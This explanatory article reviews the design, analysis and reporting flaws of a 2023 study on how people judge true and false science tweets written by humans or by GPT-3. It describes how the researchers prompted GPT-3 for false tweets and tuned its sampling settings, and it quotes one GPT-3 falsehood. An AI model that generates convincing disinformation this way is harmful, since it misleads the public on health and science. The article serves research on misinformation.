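# How Giovanni Spitale and colleagues designed their 2023 study of GPT-3 disinformation

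## What did the study set out to test, and on whom?

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), Giovanni Spitale, Nikola Biller-Andorno and Federico Germani reported an online experiment on true and false claims about science. They showed 697 people tweets written either by Twitter users or by GPT-3, a text-generating AI model from OpenAI. For each tweet, participants judged whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers concluded that people recognise accurate tweets more easily when GPT-3 writes them, and that GPT-3's false tweets deceive people slightly more often than those written by humans.

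Spitale and colleagues ran a pilot and then the main survey in October and November 2022. They posted a preprint in January 2023, and Science Advances published the final article on 28 June 2023. The figures below for the pilot, the sample-size calculation and the advertising budget come from the preprint, because the journal moved this material out of the main text.

### Authors and background

All three authors worked at the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. The university's press statement, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, names Spitale and Germani, both postdoctoral researchers, as the study's leaders. The university's staff pages *Giovanni Spitale*, *Federico Germani* and *Nikola Biller-Andorno* list their training. Spitale has a background in philosophy and wrote a doctoral dissertation on ethical dilemmas of the COVID-19 pandemic.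 Germani has a doctorate in molecular life sciences and in 2018 founded Culturico, a media platform intended to fight misinformation. Biller-Andorno, a physician and philosopher, directs the institute and worked as an ethicist at the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2002 to 2004.

The study grew out of concern about health falsehoods during the pandemic. *How to fight an infodemic* (Zarocostas, 2020) reports that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told a security conference in Munich in February 2020 that the organisation was fighting an "infodemic" as well as an epidemic. WHO's *Infodemic* page defines the word as too much information, including false or misleading information, during a disease outbreak. According to WHO's *Immunizing the public against misinformation* (2020), hundreds of people in Iran died after drinking methanol that social media messages had promoted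 as a coronavirus cure.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to respond to written instructions, or prompts. Spitale and colleagues described it as arguably the most advanced system of its kind. They also cited an early test in which readers correctly told GPT-3's articles of about 500 words from human ones 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Other researchers had already tested the model on political persuasion. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, reported an experiment in which the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Germani told Dolan (2023), in *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans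 on social media*, that the arrival of such models prompted the Zurich group to study how people perceive AI-written information.

### The tweets and the hypotheses

The survey covered 11 topics that attract false claims: climate change, vaccine safety, the theory of evolution, COVID-19, mask safety, vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, the flat Earth, 5G technology and COVID-19, antibiotics and viral infections, and the claim that COVID-19 is the same as influenza. For every topic the authors prepared four kinds of tweet:

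- organic true: a real tweet from Twitter with accurate content
- organic false: a real tweet from Twitter with at least one inaccurate or misleading statement
- synthetic true: a tweet by GPT-3 with accurate content
- synthetic false: a tweet by GPT-3 with at least one inaccurate or misleading statement

Spitale and colleagues called all the false tweets disinformation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Many researchers reserve that word for deliberate falsehood and use "misinformation" for honest error.

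The primary hypothesis, meaning the main prediction, was that disinformation from a machine is more credible than disinformation from a human. Four secondary hypotheses accompanied it:

1. Accurate information from a machine is more credible than accurate information from a human.
2. People can tell human-written from machine-written information, whether it is true or false.
3. People grow more confident in their ability to recognise disinformation after taking the survey.
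4. People grow more confident in their ability to tell synthetic from organic text after taking the survey.

To test credibility, Spitale and colleagues used a disinformation recognition score from 0 to 1, the share of tweets that participants correctly judged accurate or inaccurate. A high score means that participants believed the tweets if they were true, but recognized them as false if they were not. The primary hypothesis therefore predicts a lower score for synthetic false tweets than for organic false ones.

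### The pilot and the preregistration

The researchers first sent the survey to a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach, and then made small changes to the layout and wording. They advertised it on Facebook from 4 to 13 October 2022 to English speakers aged 16 and over. The advertisement was titled "True or False? Organic or synthetic?" and had an image made with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In the text, the researchers asked readers whether they could tell AI writing from human writing and accurate information from misinformation, and invited them to contribute to research on information ethics. Anyone who clicked therefore knew the subject of the test beforehand. The advertisement cost 122.92 euros and brought 593 clicks and 276 responses, although the researchers used 277 in their later calculations.

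The pilot gave a first indication of whether each hypothesis held. The table shows the mean of each measure. Confidence is scored from 1 (recognition is very difficult) to 5 (very easy).

| Hypothesis | Means in the pilot | Did the pilot agree with the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: false tweets | 0.86 synthetic, 0.89 organic | Yes |
| Secondary 1: true tweets | 0.78 synthetic, 0.64 organic | Yes |
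| Secondary 2: human or AI | 0.315 synthetic, 0.59 organic | No: slightly worse than guessing overall |
| Secondary 3: confidence about disinformation | 2.93 before, 3.32 after | Yes |
| Secondary 4: confidence about AI text | 2.70 before, 1.75 after | No: it fell |

These results matter for judging the preregistration, a public, dated record of a study's plan. Researchers preregister so that they cannot look at the data first and then present whatever they found as their prediction. Spitale and colleagues write that they registered their protocol on the Open Science Framework, an online research repository, before starting data collection. They give only the year, 2022, and do not specify whether "data collection" includes the pilot. In the preprint, they list the hypotheses after describing the pilot, in the part on sample size, but that order may not match the order of events. The published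 text does not establish whether they registered the hypotheses before or after they saw the pilot data.

Spitale and colleagues probably wrote at least the second and fourth secondary hypotheses before the pilot results came in, whenever they registered them. They would hardly have predicted a rise in confidence about AI text if they had just watched it drop from 2.70 to 1.75. Spitale later told Fast Company Middle East, in *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation*, that he had hoped this confidence would rise, which is consistent with that order of events.

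In the same interview, Spitale also called the finding on AI disinformation "a surprise" and said that the "main focus" had been whether people could tell organic from synthetic tweets. Yet the authors' primary hypothesis was about the credibility of disinformation, and they titled their repository record "Can AI disinform us better?" A written plan deserves more weight than a comment to a journalist after publication, but the mismatch is another reason the registration date matters. If the authors registered the plan after the pilot, they already had a hint that the primary hypothesis would hold. It would still have been a genuine prediction about new participants if they kept the pilot answers out of the final sample, but they do not state outright in the article's main text that they did.

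### How many participants did the study need?

Spitale and colleagues used the pilot to calculate how large the main study had to be. This kind of calculation uses the expected difference between two means and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The more the values vary, the more of them researchers need to detect a small difference.

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. Spitale and colleagues chose the usual power of 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of that size.

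For the primary hypothesis they entered the pilot means of 0.86 and 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected effect was small. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.12, and psychologists by convention already call 0.2 small. The standard formula for the number of values in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. With the authors' figures, n comes to about 1,090 per group. The authors allowed for slightly unequal groups and arrived at 1,084 and 1,097, or 2,181 in total. The secondary hypotheses involved larger differences and needed far smaller samples, between 27 and 197.

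The main study needed 2,181 assessments, each being one participant's judgement of one tweet. In the pilot, 277 people had produced 1,348 assessments of false tweets. The main study therefore needed about 1.62 times as many participants (2,181 ÷ 1,348). Multiplying 277 by the unrounded ratio gives 448.2, which Spitale and colleagues rounded up to a minimum of 449 people.

The standard deviation of 0.25 in this calculation looks wrong, although Spitale and colleagues do not discuss it. The calculation counts single assessments, each of which is either right (1) or wrong (0). When the mean of such values is 0.86, their standard deviation must be √(0.86 × 0.14), or about 0.35, and when the mean is 0.89, it is about 0.31. A value of 0.25 is too small for single assessments and looks more like the standard deviation of averages, such as each participant's share of correct answers, because averaging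 reduces scatter. This explanation is uncertain, because for the human-or-AI question Spitale and colleagues used 0.44, close to the 0.46 that single answers would give.

With the larger standard deviations, the required number of assessments rises from 2,181 to about 3,800. At the pilot's rate of assessments per person, that means roughly 780 participants, more than the 697 in the final analysis. The pilot's rate was low, however. Each participant saw 11 tweets, about half of them false, so the pilot's 277 participants should have made about 1,520 assessments of false tweets instead of 1,348. At the full rate of 5.5 per person, about 690 participants would have been enough.

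The final sample of 697 therefore gave the study about 80% power for its primary hypothesis. With the authors' standard deviation, the power would appear to be about 96%. Even 80% is somewhat too high, because the formula treats all assessments as independent, although each person made several. The main study still detected the effect, with scores of 0.89 for synthetic and 0.92 for organic false tweets (p = 0.0032), but the error meant that its sample size left a much smaller margin than the planned minimum of 449 suggests.

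### Recruitment, exclusions and demographics

For the main survey, Spitale and colleagues again advertised on Facebook because they wanted active users of social media. Their pilot had drawn too many women and too few people aged 18 to 54, and they acknowledged that they could not recruit a representative sample this way from the start. Instead, they checked who had answered so far and aimed the next advertisements at the missing groups.

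Spitale and colleagues ran ten Facebook advertising campaigns for a total of 492.24 euros. Seven covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, and three covered the United States alone. Almost four-fifths of the money went to campaigns for people aged 16 to 25 or 26 to 41. Campaigns aimed only at men cost about 237 euros, and those aimed only at women cost about 106 euros. Facebook displayed the advertisements about 370,000 times in all.

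The survey drew 869 responses. The researchers removed 157 incomplete ones, which left 712, and then 15 that people had finished too quickly, which left 697. A figure caption in the journal article gives the number of fast responses as 615, but this is a misprint, because removing 615 would have left only 97.

Spitale and colleagues excluded responses completed in less than 170.5 seconds. They describe this cut-off as the minimum time needed to complete the survey, but they calculated it as the average time a convenience sample took to read and answer the questions at a steady pace. This made the cut-off strict, since some of that sample were presumably faster than the average. The choice made little difference, because the rule removed only about 2% of the complete responses.

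Most of the 697 participants came from the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States and Ireland. No advertising campaign targeted Ireland, but the survey asked for nationality, so some Irish participants may have lived in one of the target countries. Most participants held a bachelor's degree, and the graduates had mainly studied social sciences and humanities, natural sciences or medical sciences. The targeted advertising did not fully correct the pilot's imbalances. Women still outnumbered men, and people aged 42 to 76 made up a large part of the sample.

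## How were the 220 tweets collected, generated and labelled?

All participants saw tweets from the same pool of 220. For each of the 11 topics, Spitale and colleagues selected five tweets of each of the four types, giving 20 tweets per topic and 55 of each type.

### Topics and organic tweets

Spitale and colleagues began with 14 topics. Their journal article lists only the 11 they kept, but their preprint lists all 14, with the number of organic tweets they found for each.

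| Topic | Organic tweets found |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 50 |
| Vaccine safety | 50 |
| Theory of evolution | 49 |
| COVID-19 | 50 |
| Mask safety | 50 |
| Vaccines and autism | 50 |
| Homeopathic treatments for cancer | 30 |
| Flat Earth | 50 |
| 5G technology and COVID-19 | 50 |
| Antibiotics and viral infections | 50 |
| COVID-19 = influenza | 50 |
| Bill Gates and population control | 0 (dropped) |
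| Inferior human races | 10 (dropped) |
| Moral AI | 0 (dropped) |

Spitale and colleagues used Twitter's advanced search, which filters tweets by words, dates and accounts, and aimed for 50 recent tweets per topic, true and false combined. Their counts for the 11 topics they kept add up to 529 tweets. They excluded one duplicate on evolution, and kept homeopathy although they had found only 30 tweets on it.

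The authors say they dropped topics either because some tweets were too ambiguous to classify as true or false or because they could not find enough tweets, but they do not say which reason applied to which topic. Ambiguity is the more likely reason for "moral AI", a label they do not explain, because science can rarely settle moral questions about AI. The ten tweets on "inferior human races" would have filled that topic's ten organic places only if exactly five had been true and five false. The zero for Bill Gates is harder to explain, because the claim that he wanted to use vaccines to shrink the world's population circulated widely during the pandemic. The authors probably discarded the tweets they found or stopped searching.

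Spitale and colleagues call the organic tweets a random sample, but they do not report their search words, the dates of the tweets or how they chose among the results. Twitter's advanced search returns tweets that match a query, sorted by prominence or date, rather than a random sample. The search words therefore affected which human tweets the study compared with GPT-3's. A search for "climate hoax", for example, will probably return blunter falsehoods than a search for "climate data".

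### How GPT-3 wrote the synthetic tweets

Spitale and colleagues sent their requests through GPT-3's application programming interface (API), which lets a program pass text to the model and receive its output. Their code read a file of prompts sorted by topic and requested ten true and ten false tweets for each. It then saved each text with its topic and the reason GPT-3 had stopped writing.

Spitale and colleagues print one example prompt, "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real", but neither version of the paper includes a prompt for a false tweet. In a later article in *Disruptive Technologies and Open Science*, Spitale, Germani and Biller-Andorno (2024) illustrate their GPT-3 work with a prompt requesting "a convincing text" on why evolution theory is a hoax, which should feel as if a human had written it. They do not say whether the survey's prompts contained similar wording.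 If they requested convincing falsehoods but only plain explanations of the truth, the instructions would account for some of the difference between GPT-3's tweets and human ones.

The authors also adjusted six settings. GPT-3 writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a score to every token that could come next. Most of the settings change how the program turns these scores into a choice:

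- Temperature controls randomness. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z ÷ T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one gives more varied and less predictable text.
- Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share, such as 90%.
- Maximum length sets the largest number of tokens GPT-3 may write.
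- Best-of makes the system write several complete answers and return the one with the highest probability per token.
- The frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time the token has already appeared, which reduces repetition.
- The presence penalty lowers the score by a fixed amount once a token has appeared at all, which encourages new words and subjects.

Spitale and colleagues tuned these settings by trial and error until the output resembled social media posts, but the paper does not list the values they chose. Someone running a disinformation campaign would also adjust GPT-3 to sound like Twitter. The study's results on whether people can tell AI text from human text may not hold for GPT-3 with its standard settings.

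Spitale and colleagues do not name the version of GPT-3 they used in either the preprint or the article. In 2022, OpenAI offered several models under that name, differing in size and training. Some had been further trained on human feedback to follow instructions better, so the version could affect both the quality of the tweets and how often GPT-3 wrote what the researchers asked for. The code in the study's online repository may identify the model, since requests to OpenAI's API have to specify one.

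When GPT-3 reached the maximum length, it sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. Spitale and colleagues write that they removed these cases. This could mean that they deleted only the unfinished sentence, but the number of requests they later counted suggests that they discarded whole texts.

### How often did GPT-3 comply?

GPT-3 did not always write the kind of tweet Spitale and colleagues asked for. They call the share of successful requests its "obedience" rate, in quotation marks because they do not believe GPT-3 has intentions. A request for a false tweet failed if the result contained only accurate information.

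GPT-3 complied with 99 of 101 requests for true tweets (98%) and 80 of 102 requests for false ones (78%). Spitale and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant (chi-square = 18.7, p < 0.0001). Their test treats every request as independent, although GPT-3 wrote up to ten tweets on the same topic from what appears to be the same prompt. The rate for false tweets also varied greatly by topic:

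| Topic | False tweets obtained / requests counted |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 10/10 |
| Vaccine safety | 10/10 |
| Theory of evolution | 10/10 |
| 5G technology and COVID-19 | 10/10 |
| Antibiotics and viral infections | 8/9 |
| Mask safety | 8/10 |
| COVID-19 and influenza | 3/4 |
| COVID-19 | 7/10 |
| Flat Earth | 6/10 |
| Homeopathic treatments for cancer | 5/9 |
| Vaccines and autism | 3/10 |

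Vaccines and autism accounted for seven of the 22 failures. Without this topic, the rate for false tweets would be 84% (77 of 92), still well below the rate for true ones.

Spitale and colleagues attribute the failures to GPT-3's training data, which came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. They argue that if these texts mostly contradict the claim in a prompt, GPT-3's output will tend to contradict it too. They infer that the data may contain more text debunking a link between vaccines and autism than text debunking the other false claims in the study.

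Spitale and colleagues did not test this explanation. They inferred what the training data contained from GPT-3's compliance, then used that inference to explain the compliance. An independent test would count the texts in the training data, or in a similar collection of web pages, that support or oppose each claim. The results by topic do not show whether the explanation is right either. GPT-3 wrote all ten false tweets on evolution and all ten on climate change, although people have debunked false claims on both topics at length online. The explanation could still be right if the web also contains many texts that deny evolution or climate change, because the balance between the two sides would then matter more than the amount of debunking.

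The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) write that the framing of a prompt can change whether a model complies, and they cite evidence that politeness makes models more likely to produce disinformation. They are discussing language models in general, not the 2023 results, but their point applies to the comparison between topics because each topic had its own prompt. Spitale and colleagues could have separated the two causes by trying several wordings for every topic.

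### The missing tweets

The compliance figures do not match the final pool of tweets. The survey needed five synthetic false tweets on every topic, but Spitale and colleagues count only three each on "vaccines and autism" and "COVID-19 and influenza".

The true tweets have a similar gap, as Spitale and colleagues give results for only ten topics, which add up to 96 successes in 98 requests. The total is 99 in 101, which leaves three successes in three requests for the missing topic. This is probably COVID-19 and influenza, which comes last in their list and also has very few requests for false tweets. GPT-3 would then have written only seven texts on this topic, including rejected ones, while the survey needed ten. Even moving rejected texts from one type to the other could not have made up the difference.

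The removal of unfinished texts may explain why Spitale and colleagues counted 203 requests instead of the 220 they had planned. But it would be strange for 13 of the 17 missing texts to concern COVID-19 and influenza. The removals also cannot explain why the survey included more tweets than the team had counted.

Spitale and colleagues most likely reran some prompts and left the extra requests out of their compliance figures. They do not mention a second run, but their supplementary results and figures contain no other explanation. If they did rerun prompts, GPT-3's actual compliance rate could be higher or lower than the published one, especially for vaccines and autism.

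### Labelling and selection

Germani and Spitale labelled both the organic and the synthetic tweets, first rating them independently and then reviewing their ratings together. Only tweets on which they agreed could enter the survey. They do not say whether this included tweets they initially disagreed on but settled in the joint review.

Spitale and colleagues judged accuracy by current scientific knowledge and counted a tweet as false if it contained a single error. They excluded debatable cases to avoid matters of opinion. In the preprint, they write that they used only tweets that were "clearly" true or false, but they dropped "clearly" from the journal article.

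Some of the published examples show how difficult labelling can be. One true tweet, which almost certainly came from a Twitter user, concerns a stepmother who died of cancer after trusting homeopathy. Its warning agrees with the science, but the raters could hardly have checked her story. One of GPT-3's tweets was "The earth is flat because it's easier to draw that way!" The statement is false, so it fits the study's definition of disinformation, but many readers would take it as a joke. Two tweets on masks were labelled false, which is open to dispute, and they differ only in their last few words. The selection therefore did not exclude near-duplicates, so the 220 tweets were slightly less varied than their number suggests.

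The authors leave out several details that readers would need to judge the labels:

- They do not say whether the raters knew which tweets came from GPT-3. The two had devised the study together, so they could easily have known, and their expectations could have affected borderline decisions.
- They report no measure of how often they agreed before the joint review. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that would occur by chance.
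- They do not explain how they picked five tweets when more than five were eligible.

The last omission matters most for the primary hypothesis. On a topic where GPT-3 had written ten suitable false tweets, Spitale and colleagues could choose among 252 sets of five. In the main study, the average scores for synthetic and organic false tweets differed by only 0.03, and each type had 55 tweets. Replacing two tweets that 90% of participants judge correctly with two that only 10% judge correctly would move the average by about the same amount (2 × 0.8 ÷ 55 = 0.029). There is no evidence that the researchers favoured convincing tweets from GPT-3. A random draw from the eligible tweets would have ruled this out, but they do not report making one.

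Because the researchers removed GPT-3's failures, participants saw only false tweets that had passed a human check. The study therefore measured how convincing GPT-3's disinformation is when a person sorts the output first, not how convincing it would be if a program posted everything GPT-3 wrote.

### Tweet images

Spitale and colleagues turned each of the 220 texts into an image that looked like a screenshot of a tweet. Their code gave each one a random name and a matching username, such as "John S." and "@john_s". Organic and synthetic tweets went through the same process, so participants could not use the account name to tell them apart. The four types of tweet also did not differ significantly in their number of characters, so length was not an obvious clue.

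### Publication of the code and prompts

Spitale and colleagues published their code, prompts, GPT-3's output, the collected tweets and the finished images in their Open Science Framework repository so that others could check and repeat the work. The repository therefore also contains a working method for producing disinformation.

Spitale and colleagues took up this problem in their 2024 article, where they describe themselves as committed supporters of open science who had begun to doubt that research should be "as open as possible". They write that someone could easily turn their GPT-3 code into a weapon by connecting it to a Twitter bot, a program that posts automatically. They consider openness valuable only as a means to other ends. They propose that researchers share work on such technologies openly only if it supports the survival of humanity, improves human lives and makes knowledge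 and technology more widely available. They suggest that ethics boards assess projects against these conditions, and that funders could still support work that fails to meet them, provided that the researchers do not release it openly.

They do not apply these conditions to their own repository or say whether they would publish it again. But they compare academics to "white-hat" hackers, who expose security flaws so that others can fix them, which suggests that they still saw a benefit in openness. The added risk from their code was probably small. By their own account, generating fake news with GPT-3 takes only two functions, one to send prompts to the model and one to read and save files, and a competent programmer could write both quickly. The prompts and tuned settings would save that programmer more work, but other researchers also need them to see how the team worded its requests for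 false tweets.

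## What did participants see, and how were their answers scored?

### The survey from start to finish

Spitale and colleagues built their questionnaire in Qualtrics, an online survey tool. Participants began by rating, from 1 to 5 as in the pilot, their ability to recognise disinformation and their ability to tell AI-written text from human text. The questionnaire also covered nationality, age, sex and education.

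The participant then saw 11 tweets, one on each topic. Qualtrics shuffled the topics and drew one of the 20 tweets on each, balancing the draws so that all 20 appeared about equally often across the sample. For every tweet, the participant answered one question about accuracy and one about origin. Each question had only two possible answers, so people who did not know had to guess. One option for origin was "real person"; the other was "computer" according to the preprint and "AI" according to the journal article.

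After the last tweet, participants rated both abilities again, and only then saw how well they had done on each question. The researchers had promised these results at the start to make the survey feel like a game, and they credit the promise with keeping dropout low. However, 18% of the responses were incomplete, and the researchers did not report testing a version of the survey without the promise.

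The 697 participants each assessed 11 tweets, for a total of 7,667 assessments, or about 35 for each of the 220 tweets and about 1,917 for each of the four types. Each participant saw only 2.75 tweets of each type on average (11 ÷ 4).

The number of tweets of each type that a person saw was also random. Each type made up a quarter of the tweets on every topic, so the probability of seeing no synthetic false tweets was 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. Roughly 29 people would therefore have had no score for this type, and about one participant in six would have missed at least one of the four types. The figure captions nevertheless give the number of participants as 697 throughout, and Spitale and colleagues do not explain how they handled the gaps.

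### How the scores work

The disinformation recognition score is a participant's share of correct answers about accuracy, and the AI recognition score is their share of correct answers about origin. Someone who guessed every time would score about 0.5 on either. An answer about accuracy counted as correct if it matched the label Germani and Spitale had given the tweet.

An invented participant might produce these results:

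| Type of tweet | Tweets seen | Accuracy judged correctly | Origin judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic true | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic true | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Organic false | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Synthetic false | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 11 | 9 | 5 |

This person's disinformation recognition score is 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82, and their AI recognition score is 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45. For synthetic false tweets alone, their disinformation recognition score is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. A score based on three tweets can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so an individual's score for one type of tweet is only a rough measure of their ability. The published results are averages over the whole sample.

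According to the preprint, Spitale and colleagues scored each true tweet by the share of people who called it accurate. For false tweets, they subtracted that share from 1. If 4 of 35 people called a false tweet accurate, its score would be 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. Subtracting a false tweet's score from 1 therefore gives the share of people who believed it.

### Did participants recognise disinformation?

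The table gives the average results for each type. The columns of percentages are conversions of the published scores.

| Type of tweet | Disinformation recognition score | Answered "accurate" | AI recognition score | Answered "real person" | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic true | 0.72 | 72% | 0.67 | 67% | 29.14 s |
| Synthetic true | 0.84 | 84% | 0.34 | 66% | 21.02 s |
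| Organic false | 0.92 | 8% | 0.60 | 60% | 23.28 s |
| Synthetic false | 0.89 | 11% | 0.40 | 60% | 19.87 s |

The primary hypothesis concerned false tweets. Participants recognised 92% of the organic ones as false and 89% of GPT-3's, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.0032). Press reports gave this gap of three percentage points as "3%". The error rate was 8% for organic tweets and 11% for GPT-3's, or about one extra mistake for every 33 false tweets. That is a proportional increase of more than a third, although rounding makes this figure imprecise.

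Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets as true, compared with 72% of the organic ones (P < 0.0001), a difference four times as large as the one for false tweets.

The result for false tweets did not hold on every topic. According to the preprint, participants recognised GPT-3's false tweets better than any other type on six of the 11 topics: climate change, evolution, COVID-19, vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and 5G. On masks and antibiotics, they recognised GPT-3's false tweets less well than any other type.

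Two false tweets about masks, the near-duplicates with disputable labels, seem to have had a large influence. More than three-quarters of the people who saw them called them accurate. The preprint does not give their origin, but their almost identical wording suggests that GPT-3 wrote both from the same prompt. If so, GPT-3's other false tweets would average at least 0.91, almost the same as the organic ones.

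Participants were also more inclined to doubt than to believe. They recognised 91% of false tweets but only 78% of true ones, and called about 44% of the tweets accurate, although half were. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* also found scepticism towards true news, which was greater when headlines appeared in a social media format than as plain text. The images of tweets in the Zurich survey may also have made participants more sceptical, as may an advertisement that announced a test on misinformation.

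### Were GPT-3's tweets more deceptive or just more believable?

Someone who distrusted everything and called all 11 tweets misinformation would get the top score of 1 on the false ones and 0 on the true ones, without being able to tell them apart. Psychologists separate this ability from a habit of distrust with signal detection theory, which compares how often people accept true statements with how often they accept false ones. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the method to false health claims.

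Participants accepted 72% of true organic tweets and 8% of false ones, a gap of 64 percentage points. They accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets and 11% of its false ones, a gap of 73 points. They were more likely to accept GPT-3's tweets, whether true or false, and were slightly better at telling its true tweets from its false ones.

The standard measure of ability in signal detection theory gives the same answer:

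d′ = z(share of true tweets accepted) − z(share of false tweets accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The result is 0.58 − (−1.41) = 1.99 for organic tweets and 0.99 − (−1.23) = 2.22 for synthetic ones. A value of 0 would mean that people could not tell true from false.

Participants did not know who had written each tweet, so they could not have deliberately judged GPT-3's tweets more leniently. Something in the texts must have made the synthetic tweets more believable. The reason may have been clearer wording, or the way the researchers prompted GPT-3 and selected its tweets.

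Overall, participants correctly judged the accuracy of 87% of GPT-3's tweets and 82% of the organic tweets (P < 0.0001). This difference depends on the survey's even mix of true and false tweets. At the published rates, people would make more mistakes about GPT-3's tweets than about organic ones only if over 80% of the tweets they read were false. The proportion could be that high in a disinformation campaign, but probably not in an ordinary Twitter feed.

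### Could participants tell AI from human writing?

The average AI recognition score was 0.50, the same as guessing. It was 0.63 for organic tweets and 0.37 for synthetic ones (P < 0.0001) because participants attributed about 63% of the tweets in each group to a real person. The gap therefore reflects their tendency to answer "real person", not an ability to recognize human writing. A participant who always gave that answer would score 1 on organic tweets and 0 on synthetic ones.

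Participants' guesses about who wrote a tweet depended more on whether it was true than on who had actually written it. They attributed about two-thirds of the true tweets to a person, but only 60% of the false ones. Spitale and colleagues are right that a tweet's accuracy did not affect people's ability to identify its author, since the average score was 0.50 for both true and false tweets.

In the main survey, GPT-3's tweets passed as human 66% of the time when true and 60% when false, compared with 67% and 60% for organic tweets. These results do not support what Germani told Dolan, who covered the study for PsyPost, that the most surprising discovery was that AI text passed as human more often than human text did. His remark does fit the pilot, in which participants attributed 68.5% of synthetic tweets and 59% of organic ones to a person. He may have been thinking of the pilot, or of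 particular tweets from the main survey. The preprint shows 15 synthetic tweets, 12 of them true, that more than three-quarters of readers thought a human had written. Only one organic tweet, which praised homeopathy for cancer, seemed AI-written to that many readers.

Later work with other language models also found that accurate AI text was harder to recognise as AI-written than false AI text. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people about the origin and truth of news texts. Participants identified 44.6% of the accurate AI texts as AI-written, compared with 58.6% of the false ones.

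Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also found no significant difference between ratings of human and AI text. Their evidence is weaker on this point because about 98% of the texts came from AI, leaving very few human texts for comparison. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers AI-generated content more broadly. In 17 of its 30 studies, researchers reported that they were not confident people could do better than chance.

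### Response times

Participants spent the longest on organic true tweets, averaging 29.14 seconds, and the least time on synthetic false ones, averaging 19.87 seconds. Overall, they averaged 26.21 seconds per organic tweet and 20.44 seconds per synthetic tweet (P < 0.0001). At these rates, the 11 tweets took a little over four minutes.

The article also gives averages of 25.07 seconds for true tweets and 21.97 seconds for false ones (P < 0.0001). The 21.97 may be a misprint, because the averages for the two types of false tweet imply about 21.58. This discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

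Spitale and colleagues infer that GPT-3's text is easier to read and understand. This is plausible, since the types of tweet did not differ significantly in length and participants also judged the synthetic tweets more accurately overall. But the researchers did not test comprehension. People may also decide quickly because a text sounds familiar, or slowly because a real tweet refers to a conversation they cannot see. The researchers do not say whether the response times cover one question or both. They report average times without medians, and a few people who left the survey open while doing something else could have raised those averages.

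The time participants took to complete the survey had almost no correlation with their disinformation recognition score (r = 0.004) or their AI recognition score (r = −0.006). The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

### Changes in confidence

Participants' average confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 before they read the tweets to 3.49 afterwards. Their confidence in recognising AI text fell from 2.69 to 1.70, although the researchers had predicted a rise. Both changes were statistically significant (P < 0.0001). The article gives the starting value for AI text as 2.79 in one place, but as 2.69 in two others, including the figure caption.

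Spitale and colleagues suggest that practice with false claims made people more confident that they could recognize disinformation. They base this on inoculation theory, the idea that critical exposure to misinformation helps people resist it later. To explain why people became less confident that they could recognize AI text, they propose a "resignation theory", in which people faced with a lot of information that is hard to judge may give up trying to assess it.

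The survey cannot test either explanation because it had no comparison group that rated its confidence twice without seeing the tweets, and it didn't measure whether people stopped trying. A simpler explanation is that participants noticed how hard each task was. They judged the tweets' accuracy correctly about 84% of the time but did no better than chance at telling whether a person or GPT-3 had written them.

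The preprint offers some support for this account. People who scored higher at recognising disinformation tended to gain more confidence in that ability (r = 0.27). They had not yet seen their results, so they apparently had some sense of how well they were doing. For AI text, the change in confidence was unrelated to the score (r = 0.009). The researchers did not test participants again afterwards, so higher confidence does not show that anyone had become better at recognising disinformation.

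Disinformation recognition scores rose with education, and people aged 18 to 41 were somewhat better than older participants at judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet. Education and age each accounted for only about 2 to 3% of the variation in those respective scores.

### GPT-3 as a fact-checker

The researchers also had GPT-3 classify the tweets as true or false. It correctly classified 89% of the false tweets and 64% of the true ones. The journal article compares this with 90% and 78% for people, and concludes that humans evaluate information better. GPT-3 also judged whether each tweet came from a person or an AI. It could not tell them apart either, but the figures are in the online repository, not the article.

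Neither version of the paper makes clear which tweets GPT-3 rated. The main text refers to the full set of 220, but the figure captions refer only to organic tweets. The percentages the preprint gives for people, 92% and 72%, are the averages for organic tweets alone.

GPT-3 scored 64% on the true tweets, and the strength of the evidence that people did better depends on how many of those tweets it rated. If it rated all 110, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the human score of 78% lies outside it. If it rated only the 55 organic ones, the margin is about 13 points, and the human score on those tweets, 72%, lies within it, so the evidence is weak.

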